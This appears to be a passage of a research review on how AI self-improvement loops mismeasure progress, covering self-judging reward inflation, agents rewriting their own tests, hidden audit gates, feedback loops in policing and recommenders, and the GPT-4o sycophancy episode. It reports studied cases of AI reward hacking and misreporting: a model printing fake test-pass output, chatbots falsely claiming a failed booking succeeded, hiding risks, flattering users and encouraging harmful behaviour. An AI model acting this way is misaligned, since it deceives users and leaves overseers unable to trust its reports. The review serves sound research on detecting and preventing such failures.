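An outside judge can also reduce inflation when it supplies the reward. When Zhou trained the Qwen model on a Llama judge's verdicts, the final gap was 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on a test set of the same size. A gap of 0.40 is still far too large for the score to measure accuracy.

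Choosing a dissimilar judge may matter more than choosing a strong one, up to a point. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on the same data, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three-company frontier panel (91.5% against 93.3%) because the small judges made many more errors. On harder safety comparisons, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, slightly better than the frontier panel's 68.0%.

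### Making the judge answer first

Changing how the judge reached its verdict worked in Zhou's experiment. Zhou had first tried a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a test on 128 questions.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the system's answer as accepted only if it matched the judge's. The judge could still see the system's answer throughout. The false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. A Llama judge also improved, to 3.5%.

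The reason is that a judge working independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems without seeing the system's answer, so its limit was 0.07. The 0.719 under the earlier prompt was about ten times that, which means the judge either let the visible answer influence its own or never solved the problem itself.

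Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge more room to reason. Judges that saw the answer they were scoring could write at most 256 tokens. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the system's answer could write up to 2,048 tokens and had its reasoning mode switched on.

Zhou also used such a judge, which never saw the system's answer, to supply the training reward. Over three runs with the Qwen model, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

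Having a judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this by having a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and letting a judge choose among them. When an 8B judge committed to its own solution first, the gap between its verdict on the chosen program and the true success rate fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

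Even a judge that commits to its own answer first may make the same mistakes as the system. If it is right on 40% of the questions that the system gets wrong, and its wrong answers match the system's 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data, it will accept 36% of the system's wrong answers. This reward is close to the majority-vote reward because it depends on agreement between two solutions. Zhou's runs with this reward lasted only two rounds, whereas training on majority votes often took hundreds of updates to collapse.

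The largest limitation concerns open-ended work, such as essays or research plans, which has no single answer that a program can match. A judge could write its own essay first, but rewarding similarity to it would penalise good essays that took a different approach. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to marking criteria or executable tests instead, and leaves this to future work. Fixed criteria would stop the judge from adjusting its standards to suit each essay. The judge would still have to decide whether the essay met them, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favour their own work even when a program could check the criteria.

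## What happens when an agent writes the tests it must pass?

An agent that maintains its own tests can change the standard whenever it changes its work, whereas fixed criteria at least hold every version of a system to the same standard. Coding agents often edit a program and its tests together because people can't rewrite the specification after every edit.

The scores before and after such an edit come from different tests, so a higher score may mean only that the tests became easier. The edit is an example of *criterion drift*, a change in the tests or the judge between rounds that puts the rounds' scores on different scales. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists criterion drift among the reasons a reported gain may not be genuine.

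A rise in the score has two parts:

rise = (new program on old tests − old program on old tests) + (new program on new tests − new program on old tests)

When an agent rewrites both a program and its tests, the change in score has two parts. The first is the change in the program, as far as the old tests can detect it, and the second is the change in the tests. Suppose a program passes 6 of its 10 tests. The agent rewrites both, and the new program passes 9 of the 10 new tests but would pass only 5 of the old ones. The score rises by 30 percentage points because the change in the program lowers it by 10 and the change in the tests raises it by 40. A log that records only the two scores, 60% and 90%, doesn't show that the new program does worse on the old tests.

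This can happen without cheating. An agent that wrongly assumes a ball always bounces at the same angle will write a program for that angle and then test it at that angle. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests although the robot never completed the task. Changing the standard can also be right, for example if an old test was wrong.

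### Ten rounds of Atari

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such scores can drift from real performance. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and an initial set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the current program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests.

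The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1, usually the share of tests passed. The researchers measured real performance by averaging the program's points over 30 complete games that the model never saw. These games also ran under slightly different conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeated the program's previous move instead of the one the program had just chosen.

| Game | Random play | Human player | Final programs of the seven models | Their self-scores | Programs worse than random |
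|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0 to 19.1 | 0.77 to 1.00 | 1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 0 to 310 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 to 110 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 180 to 1,572 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 2 |

All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the resulting programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5 finished with a self-score of 1.00 in every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored no points. On Ms. Pac-Man, the best program of the seven had the lowest self-score.

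The count of 15 makes the failures look slightly worse than they were. Six of them are Pong programs that lost every point and scored −21.0, barely below the −20.7 that random play scores. The other nine fell further below random play, and five of those scored zero in games where random play earns points.

A self-score of 1.00 also doesn't guarantee any particular number of points. A test might check only that the paddle moves towards the ball, and a poor program could legitimately pass it. Part of the gap may come from the altered conditions, which an outside tester would also have missed without knowing about them. The experiment shows that the self-scores were a poor guide to play, but not how much better someone else's tests would have been.

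### Failing to find a good program, and failing to keep one

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a bad program. In a *failure to discover*, the agent never finds a good program and has no reason to keep looking, because it already passes its own tests. In a *failure to retain*, the agent finds a good program but later overwrites it with a worse one that passes its new tests.

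One run on Breakout shows the second failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The share of tests passed stayed near 100% throughout, so the agent had no sign that its score had fallen.

The two failures need different remedies. Saving a copy of the best program keeps an agent from losing it, provided that something can recognise which program is best. An agent that has never written a good program needs more informative feedback instead.

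Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to overwrite good programs, while stronger ones are more stable but still misjudge how their programs will perform. Their figures give this limited support. In a comparison of four models on Breakout, GPT-5.5's final program scored 9.5 points less than its best one, a larger loss than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 5.8 or MiniMax-M2.7's 2.3. But a small loss doesn't show that a model is stable, because a model whose best score is low has few points to lose.

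### The limit on what a gate can learn

A *gate* is a rule that decides whether to accept a new version. It can make two mistakes: rejecting a version that is no worse than the current one, or accepting one that is worse. Guo and colleagues show that the quality of the evidence limits how rare both mistakes can be:

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the *total variation distance* between what the agent would see if the new version were sound and what it would see if the version were worse. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any observable event differs between the two cases. TV is 0 if the evidence would look the same in both cases and 1 if the evidence always reveals which case is true.

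A gate accepts a version when certain evidence appears. Let a be the probability of that evidence when the version is sound, and b the probability when it is worse. The gate's false-rejection rate is 1 − a and its false-acceptance rate is b, so they add up to 1 − (a − b). The difference a − b can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of evidence in the two cases, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV.

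Suppose the agent's tests pass 95% of sound versions and 85% of worse ones, and the gate uses only the pass/fail result. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.10, so the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates add up to at least 0.90. Accepting every version that passes reaches this minimum, with a false-rejection rate of 0.05 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.85. A stricter gate would accept fewer bad versions but reject more good ones. Deciding by coin flip gives a total of 1, so the test results are only slightly better than no evidence.

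The limit doesn't show that an agent's own tests are always this weak. Tests that run full games under realistic conditions could have a TV close to 1, whoever wrote them. The formula also applies to outside evidence, which helps only if it distinguishes good versions from bad ones better than the agent's evidence does.

### A check that the agent can't see

To supply outside evidence, Guo and colleagues designed the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide what to keep. One round works as follows:

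1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and SEAL rejects them at once if they fail basic validity checks.
2. An outside program runs the new and current versions on the same hidden instances of the game. The agent can't choose or see these, and they don't overlap with its own tests or the final evaluation.
3. SEAL accepts the new version if its average score is no more than a small margin below the current one's. The margin is a fixed percentage of the current score or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.
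4. After a rejection, SEAL restores both the previous program and the previous tests.
5. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the version. It never sees the scores, the margin or the hidden instances.

With a margin of 10%, for example, a version that scores 18 could replace one that scores 20. The margin stops small random differences from blocking good changes, but it also permits a slow decline, because SEAL compares each version with the current one, not the best so far. Five accepted changes that each lowered the score by 10% would take it from 20 to below 12.

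Guo and colleagues call the hidden comparison an audit. In this report's terms, it is a development signal, because the system uses it to decide what to keep, and the audit is the set of 30 separate games.

The researchers tested six models on Breakout, with three runs per condition. These are the average final scores:

| Model | No protection | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
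|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no protection. The researchers also tried two other rules for the agent's own tests, one that allowed only changes that made the tests stricter and one that required the program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with no protection. Stricter tests can still cover the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial opponent after losing most of its skill. Neither rule compares the new program with the current one under the same conditions.

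Revealing the scores after a rejection removed much of SEAL's benefit. The average over the six models fell from 21.5 to 15.4, probably because the agents began to write programs aimed at the hidden check. Five models scored lower and one stayed the same. If revealing the scores made no difference, all five changes would be drops about once in 32 times. The size of the drop is less certain, because more than half of it comes from Doubao, whose three scores under SEAL spanned about 52 points.

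SEAL also helped in other games. In 12 comparisons on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, it raised the average final score in nine, left two unchanged and lowered one slightly. Both unchanged scores were in Pong, where the programs scored −21 with or without SEAL, as would be expected if the agents never found a program worth keeping.

Even with a hidden check, a system can accept a worse program. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a second program that raised the score on the hidden check from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the separate evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 proposals, which prevented further losses but left the worse program in place.

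### How much of the benefit comes from rollback?

SEAL makes two changes at once, bringing in outside evidence and restoring the old version after a rejection. The agents also made different numbers of proposals across the conditions in the table, so some of the gain could have come from extra search.

Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Breakout, in which they gave four models the same number of proposals under each condition. The internal gate used the agent's own tests but restored the previous program and tests after a rejection, as SEAL does.

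| Condition | Average final score | Average loss from best to final program | Average number of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Internal gate with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The internal gate produced a 6.2-point gain, about 80% of SEAL's 7.7-point gain. All three conditions reached similar peaks, and the two with rollback maintained their gains. Rollback therefore explains much of the benefit in this comparison, and outside evidence added 1.5 points on average. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the internal gate did slightly better than SEAL.

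The internal gate did less well in the earlier table, where it beat having no protection for only two of the five models that finished. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 with the gate there but scored 19.9 in the comparison with equal proposals. With so few runs, the value of outside evidence remains uncertain. The results support rolling back bad changes more strongly than they support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that an outside check is necessary.

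### When the tests stay fixed

It is safer to let the agent rewrite everything except its tests. A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark scores. Their coding agent edited its own tools and procedures, and they tested each new version on public programming benchmarks.

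After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent couldn't make those problems easier, so criterion drift can't explain the rise. On a second benchmark that wasn't used during those rounds, the final agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original.

Fixed tests don't help if the system accepts the model's own account of the results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine project, the model produced text that looked like the output of a passing test when no test had run. A loop that treats such text as evidence is closed even though its tests never change. To prevent this, the outside program that runs the tests must also record the results.

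### Changing the judge on purpose

Some work has no benchmark. For example, no program can reliably grade a new proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. But human experts have graded collections of existing proofs, and developers can use those grades to measure how well a model grades proofs, even when they can't directly measure how well a model writes them.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, used this difference to let a system improve its judge along with its work. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system searches through versions of its own code, and it controls changes of judge in four steps:

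1. It freezes one judge, which scores all new work for a period called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, it develops rival judges and scores them on a fixed reference set of human decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it beats the current judge on the reference set.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because scores from the two judges aren't comparable.

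The comparison in the third step uses a deliberately low estimate of each judge's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values that fit its record. A judge that is right on 8 of 10 cases counts as 53% accurate, and one that is right on 80 of 100 counts as about 73% accurate. This makes a judge less likely to win because of a short run of luck.

A frozen judge avoids criterion drift, but a system can still learn to exploit it, so the judge might need to be replaced. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same reviewer throughout a search for better writers of scientific papers, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's test papers. Its accuracy on human-labelled papers was only 78%, compared with 91% when better reviewers could replace it.

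The results for mathematical proofs are harder to interpret. Three model judges marked proofs of 20 olympiad problems on a scale of 0 to 7. The system's best prover (the part that writes proofs) averaged 4.33, and a human-built pipeline for such problems averaged 4.07. However, one judge was the grader that had evolved with the prover. Without that grader's scores, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-built pipeline 4.08.

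The lead therefore came entirely from the system's own grader. Judging from the averages, this grader gave the prover about 4.9 and the human-built pipeline about 4.1. It gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, while the other two judges gave full marks to 40% and 45%. The grader may have been right, since it agreed with human grades more often than the other judges did on a separate set of proofs. But it had helped to select this prover, which may have learned to exploit the grader's remaining errors. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts marked the new proofs. With only 20 problems, the standard error of each average is about 0.4, so neither comparison shows a reliable difference.

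A high score on the fixed reference set also doesn't guarantee that a new judge will be useful inside the loop. In a search for better coding agents, successive code reviewers scored higher on the reference set, but every reviewer before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing programs it saw during the search. The last one accepted 21% of failing programs, but only 35% of working ones.

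The best coding agent appeared before that last reviewer took over. It solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a search without an evolving reviewer. Since the early reviewers approved almost everything, their verdicts probably explain little of the two-task lead.

A system can also change its standard to correct a known fault. In the comparison search, which never changed its judge, the reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues' system therefore took AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, but its accuracy on human-labelled papers was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier version. Its lower acceptance rate doesn't mean the papers had got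 worse.

### What a simple trial run adds

An agent can write its own checking tools without controlling the standard by which it is judged. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one model, the optimizer, improves another model's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and workflow around that model. The optimizer could also rewrite its own harness, but the method of scoring and selecting versions stayed fixed.

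In their first experiment, some optimizers could try a draft on one training task before submitting it and see whether the task's tests passed. Others could only read records of past attempts and wait for the next round's scores. The researchers then evaluated the improved agents on 108 new software problems.

| Optimizer | Can rewrite its own harness | Can try a draft first | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
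| None (starting harness) | – | – | 34.0% |
| Existing optimizer | no | no | 39.2% |
| With self-rewriting | yes | no | 31.8% |
| With trial runs | no | yes | 39.8% |
| With both | yes | yes | 41.1% |

Without trial runs, the self-rewriting optimizer recorded untested lessons in its own instructions, and none of its versions beat the starting harness on validation tasks. The selection rule therefore returned the starting harness, so 31.8% and 34.0% are two measurements of that same harness. Adding trial runs raised the result by 9.3 points for the self-rewriting optimizer but by only 0.6 for the ordinary one. Each result comes from a single search run, so the experiment suggests, but doesn't establish, that self-rewriting depends on trial runs.

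Wang and colleagues also explain mathematically why rereading old records can't replace a trial. Suppose a failure has two possible causes that need different repairs, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Let β measure how similar the existing evidence would look under the two causes, from 0 (it reveals the cause) to 1 (it looks the same). However carefully the optimizer studies that evidence,

chance of choosing the wrong repair ≥ λ × (1 − λ) × β²

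If the causes are equally likely and the overlap β is 0.8, the optimizer will choose wrongly at least 16% of the time. A trial adds new evidence if its result depends on the cause. By the companion formula, two trials that each halve the remaining overlap let an ideal optimizer cut its error rate to 10% or less.

The full VERSE system adds more thorough trials, running a draft on up to three of the tasks it should fix and counting a task as fixed only if the draft passes it twice. Other tools replay a failure to see whether it recurs and change single steps to find its cause. The best resulting harness solved 42.3% of the new problems, compared with 39.2% for the strongest existing method. On a newer set in five programming languages, the figures were 37.7% and 29.3%.

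## Can a loop close through users and collected data?

A loop can also close through the outside world, without the system grading itself. A system in use often influences which events people record, what those events are, and which users stay to give ratings. So although crime records, loan repayments and users' ratings come from people the system doesn't control, the sample they provide for judging the system depends on what it did.

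### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and an officer who spends a day in either has a 10% chance of finding an incident. For historical reasons, the officer goes to district A on 60% of days and to district B on 40%. After 100 days, the record will contain about six incidents from A and four from B. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded incidents will keep the 60/40 split, and the next 100 days of records will seem to justify it.

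The loop is closed because the program uses the record of incidents to choose where patrols go, and patrols can add to that record without any change in crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball represents a recorded incident and its colour represents the district. Each day, the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

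With equal crime rates, A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B, this value is 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. More patrols don't bring it closer to the correct 50%.

If the rates differ even slightly, the share drifts. For rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues proved that the program ends up sending every patrol to B, although B has only 52% of the crime. This is the limit after endless patrols, and the share can approach it very slowly. Ignoring chance, when A's record has grown by a factor of g, B's has grown by a factor of g^1.1. If each district starts with 100 incidents, B has 56% of the record by the time A has 1,000, and 67% by the time A has 100,000.

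Larger differences and discarding old records both speed up the drift. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols in proportion to drug use, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 days.

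The remedy is to weight each incident by the inverse of the probability of a patrol in that district. In the 60/40 example, A's six incidents count as 6/0.6 = 10 and B's four as 4/0.4 = 10. In general, if an officer visits a district with probability p and finds an incident there with probability c, the expected weighted count per day is

p × c × (1/p) = c

The patrol probability cancels, so patrols no longer affect the average. Ensign and colleagues used a variant that discards records at random. In this example, it drops 60% of A's records and 40% of B's, which leaves an average of 2.4 from each. They tested it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, and changed only the input data. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct value. With it, they fluctuated around that value, though still noisily.

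The correction needs some patrols in every district, because weighting can't recover incidents from a district that nobody visits. Rare visits also make the weighted record noisy, because an incident in a district with a 1% chance of a patrol counts as 100. The correction also works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If they stop and search more people per patrol in A, the weighted record will still overstate crime there.

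In the model, residents' crime reports don't depend on where police patrol, so they reduce the error. When Ensign and colleagues gave these reports the same weight as officers' discoveries, the patrol split was closer to the correct one but still wrong. The simulation assumed that residents report crime at its true rate, but they often don't.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the policing model, patrols change the record but not the amount of crime. A prediction can also change the event it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They define a model's performative risk as

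PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ)

θ is the model's settings, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises when people act on the model's predictions. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. In this formula, θ affects both the predictions and the data, so a new model can lower the risk by predicting better or by changing what happens.

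A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data it causes at least as well as any other model fits those same data, so retraining on them returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model can be a poor choice. Suppose a bank predicts that 20% of a group will default and charges high interest, and 20% do default. If it had predicted 10% and charged less, 10% would have defaulted. Both predictions fit the data they cause, but the first leads to twice as many defaults and has a higher average squared error (0.16 against 0.09).

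The bank can't discover this from its own records, which contain only loans at the high rate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal from the data that results from using it. To find the better policy, the bank would have to offer some borrowers the lower rate.

The problem is smaller when outcomes respond only weakly to predictions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss function is also suitably smooth and curved, repeated retraining converges to a stable model that is close to an optimal one.

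A performatively optimal model isn't necessarily the one people would want either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads moves towards the prediction. With one choice of numbers that fits their formulas, the stable model predicts 75%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the resulting chance is only 77%. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its prediction makes the coin more predictable. If the outcome were a person's behaviour, reducing error this way could harm that person.

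### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

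OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

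Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare people given the new version with people given the old one. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The Decoder's account of a *New York Times* investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, adds that users returned more often to the new version, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned against releasing it.

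The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattering replies that users liked could earn a reward in training and then count in the update's favour before release. The expert testers' impressions were less precise, but they didn't depend on whether users felt flattered.

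It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the rating reward. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

### Do people rate agreement more highly?

Experiments partly support the idea that users prefer sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more.

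Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given extra instructions on how to treat users, ranging from an "objective" version told to put accuracy first to a highly sycophantic one told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. When a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version stayed accurate on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary model on 59.6% and the most sycophantic version on 8.7%. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

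However, users did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. Ratings like these would discourage a model from disagreeing with users, but might not keep rewarding more flattery. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed small differences. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, so they don't show that people marked down correct answers.

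### Training a chatbot to earn Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured what happens when user reactions become a reward. Users of Meta's chatbot gave about 0.1% of messages a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a small model on a million past replies to predict which ones would receive this reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but differed in how much the predicted chance of a Love reaction counted. The researchers compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

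| Version | Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in actual Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a Love reaction as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations unnecessarily. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

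The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% rise. If replies containing "bye" were still twice as likely to earn a reaction, the extra goodbyes would add only about 2%. Much of the rest may come from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed, which some users may really have preferred. The helpfulness score, which came from a learned grader, suggests that the replies became less useful in other ways.

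The predictor had looked reliable before the researchers used it as a reward. Across ten earlier models that had not trained on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in actual Love reactions. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more of them. But this accuracy couldn't show that replies with more Love reactions were better.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

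Repeated training on user data can still work well for the developer's chosen goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, conversations with each version supplied data for the next. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased user engagement.

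Version 12 was the exception. A grader trained on user conversations rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the grader couldn't score reliably, much as in the over-optimisation experiments. A second grader, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, had rated version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large disagreement between the graders, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning, although the 65% limit is based largely on this one failure.

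Graders also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 identified the reply that people preferred in 61% of that month's live chats, but in only 50% to 51% of chats in three later batches, no better than guessing. New data restored much of the accuracy, so a grader that was never updated would not have been a safe substitute for fresh feedback.

Even a randomised test can mislead if its measure counts only the people who stay. Suppose ten people chat for 60 minutes a week and ten others for 10 minutes, an average of 35. If a new version drives away the lighter users, the average among active users rises to 60 although nobody chats for longer. Nie and colleagues therefore needed their second measure, the average share of periods in which each user was active. It would fall if the lighter users left. Both measures rose for the most successful versions, so departures alone can't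 explain the gains. Neither measure shows whether people benefited from spending more time with the characters.

Recommender systems have the same difficulty. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a loop in which people's choices train the system and its recommendations influence their later choices. In simulations for *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the platform benefited most when a user kept clicking at a fixed rate. The user's own benefit, which was measured as lower the further they were drawn from their original opinions, could then fall below zero.

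### Replies that change what the user does

A chatbot's reply can also change the user's next action, and with it the next rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it at first and rate the conversation more highly. After several rounds of training on these ratings, a small Llama model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users chose the harmful action.

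In another task, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking task is unrealistic. They also trained a simulated therapy chatbot, which learned to encourage harmful behaviour when every user rewarded it for doing so. Many real users would probably rate honest advice more highly, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only some users responded well to harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately. This could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users. The trained models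 often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

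## What makes a measurement independent of the system it measures?

The chatbot in the ticket-booking task did not control the users who rated it, but it learned to raise their ratings without doing better work. A measurement can therefore come from outside a system without being independent of it. The word "independent" is slightly wrong, because a measurement that didn't depend on the system at all would be useless. A good measurement depends on the system, but only through the quality it is meant to measure.

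### Equal quality, equal scores

Stated exactly, once we know the quality of an output, its score should tell us nothing more about which system or version produced it. Let S be the score, Q the target quality and X the version. The condition, a form of *conditional independence*, is

P(S | Q, X) = P(S | Q)

In words, outputs of equal quality have the same chance of each score, whichever version wrote them.

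An answer key is independent of the model it grades because it rejects every wrong answer, whoever wrote it. The Qwen model that Zhou trained on its own verdicts was not an independent judge. It accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. In an equal mix of wrong answers from the two versions, about 58% of the accepted ones would come from the trained version, compared with 50% under an independent judge.

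We can draw the condition as a diagram with boxes for version, quality and score. One arrow runs from version to quality, because some versions work better than others, and another runs from quality to score. The condition holds if these arrows are the only connection between version and score. A direct arrow from version to score breaks it, for example when a new version writes in a style that the judge likes or edits its own tests. An arrow from score back to version also breaks it. In the null loop, all versions had the same quality, but the loop kept the one with the highest score, so a high score still indicated which version it had kept.

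Some poor measurements also meet the condition. A coin toss meets it but gives no information about quality, so a useful measurement must also respond to quality. A judge that gives every version ten points too many meets it too. Its scores are too high, but the differences between versions are correct.

Psychologists call the same condition *measurement invariance*. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a questionnaire about agreeableness. Some people give the answers they think others will approve of. If the questionnaire is invariant, two equally agreeable people get the same score on each item, apart from measurement error, however much they want to look good. The condition also applies to one person over time. A questionnaire meant to track someone's agreeableness from day to day may partly track their mood.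 An improvement loop faces this second problem, because it compares a system with its own earlier versions.

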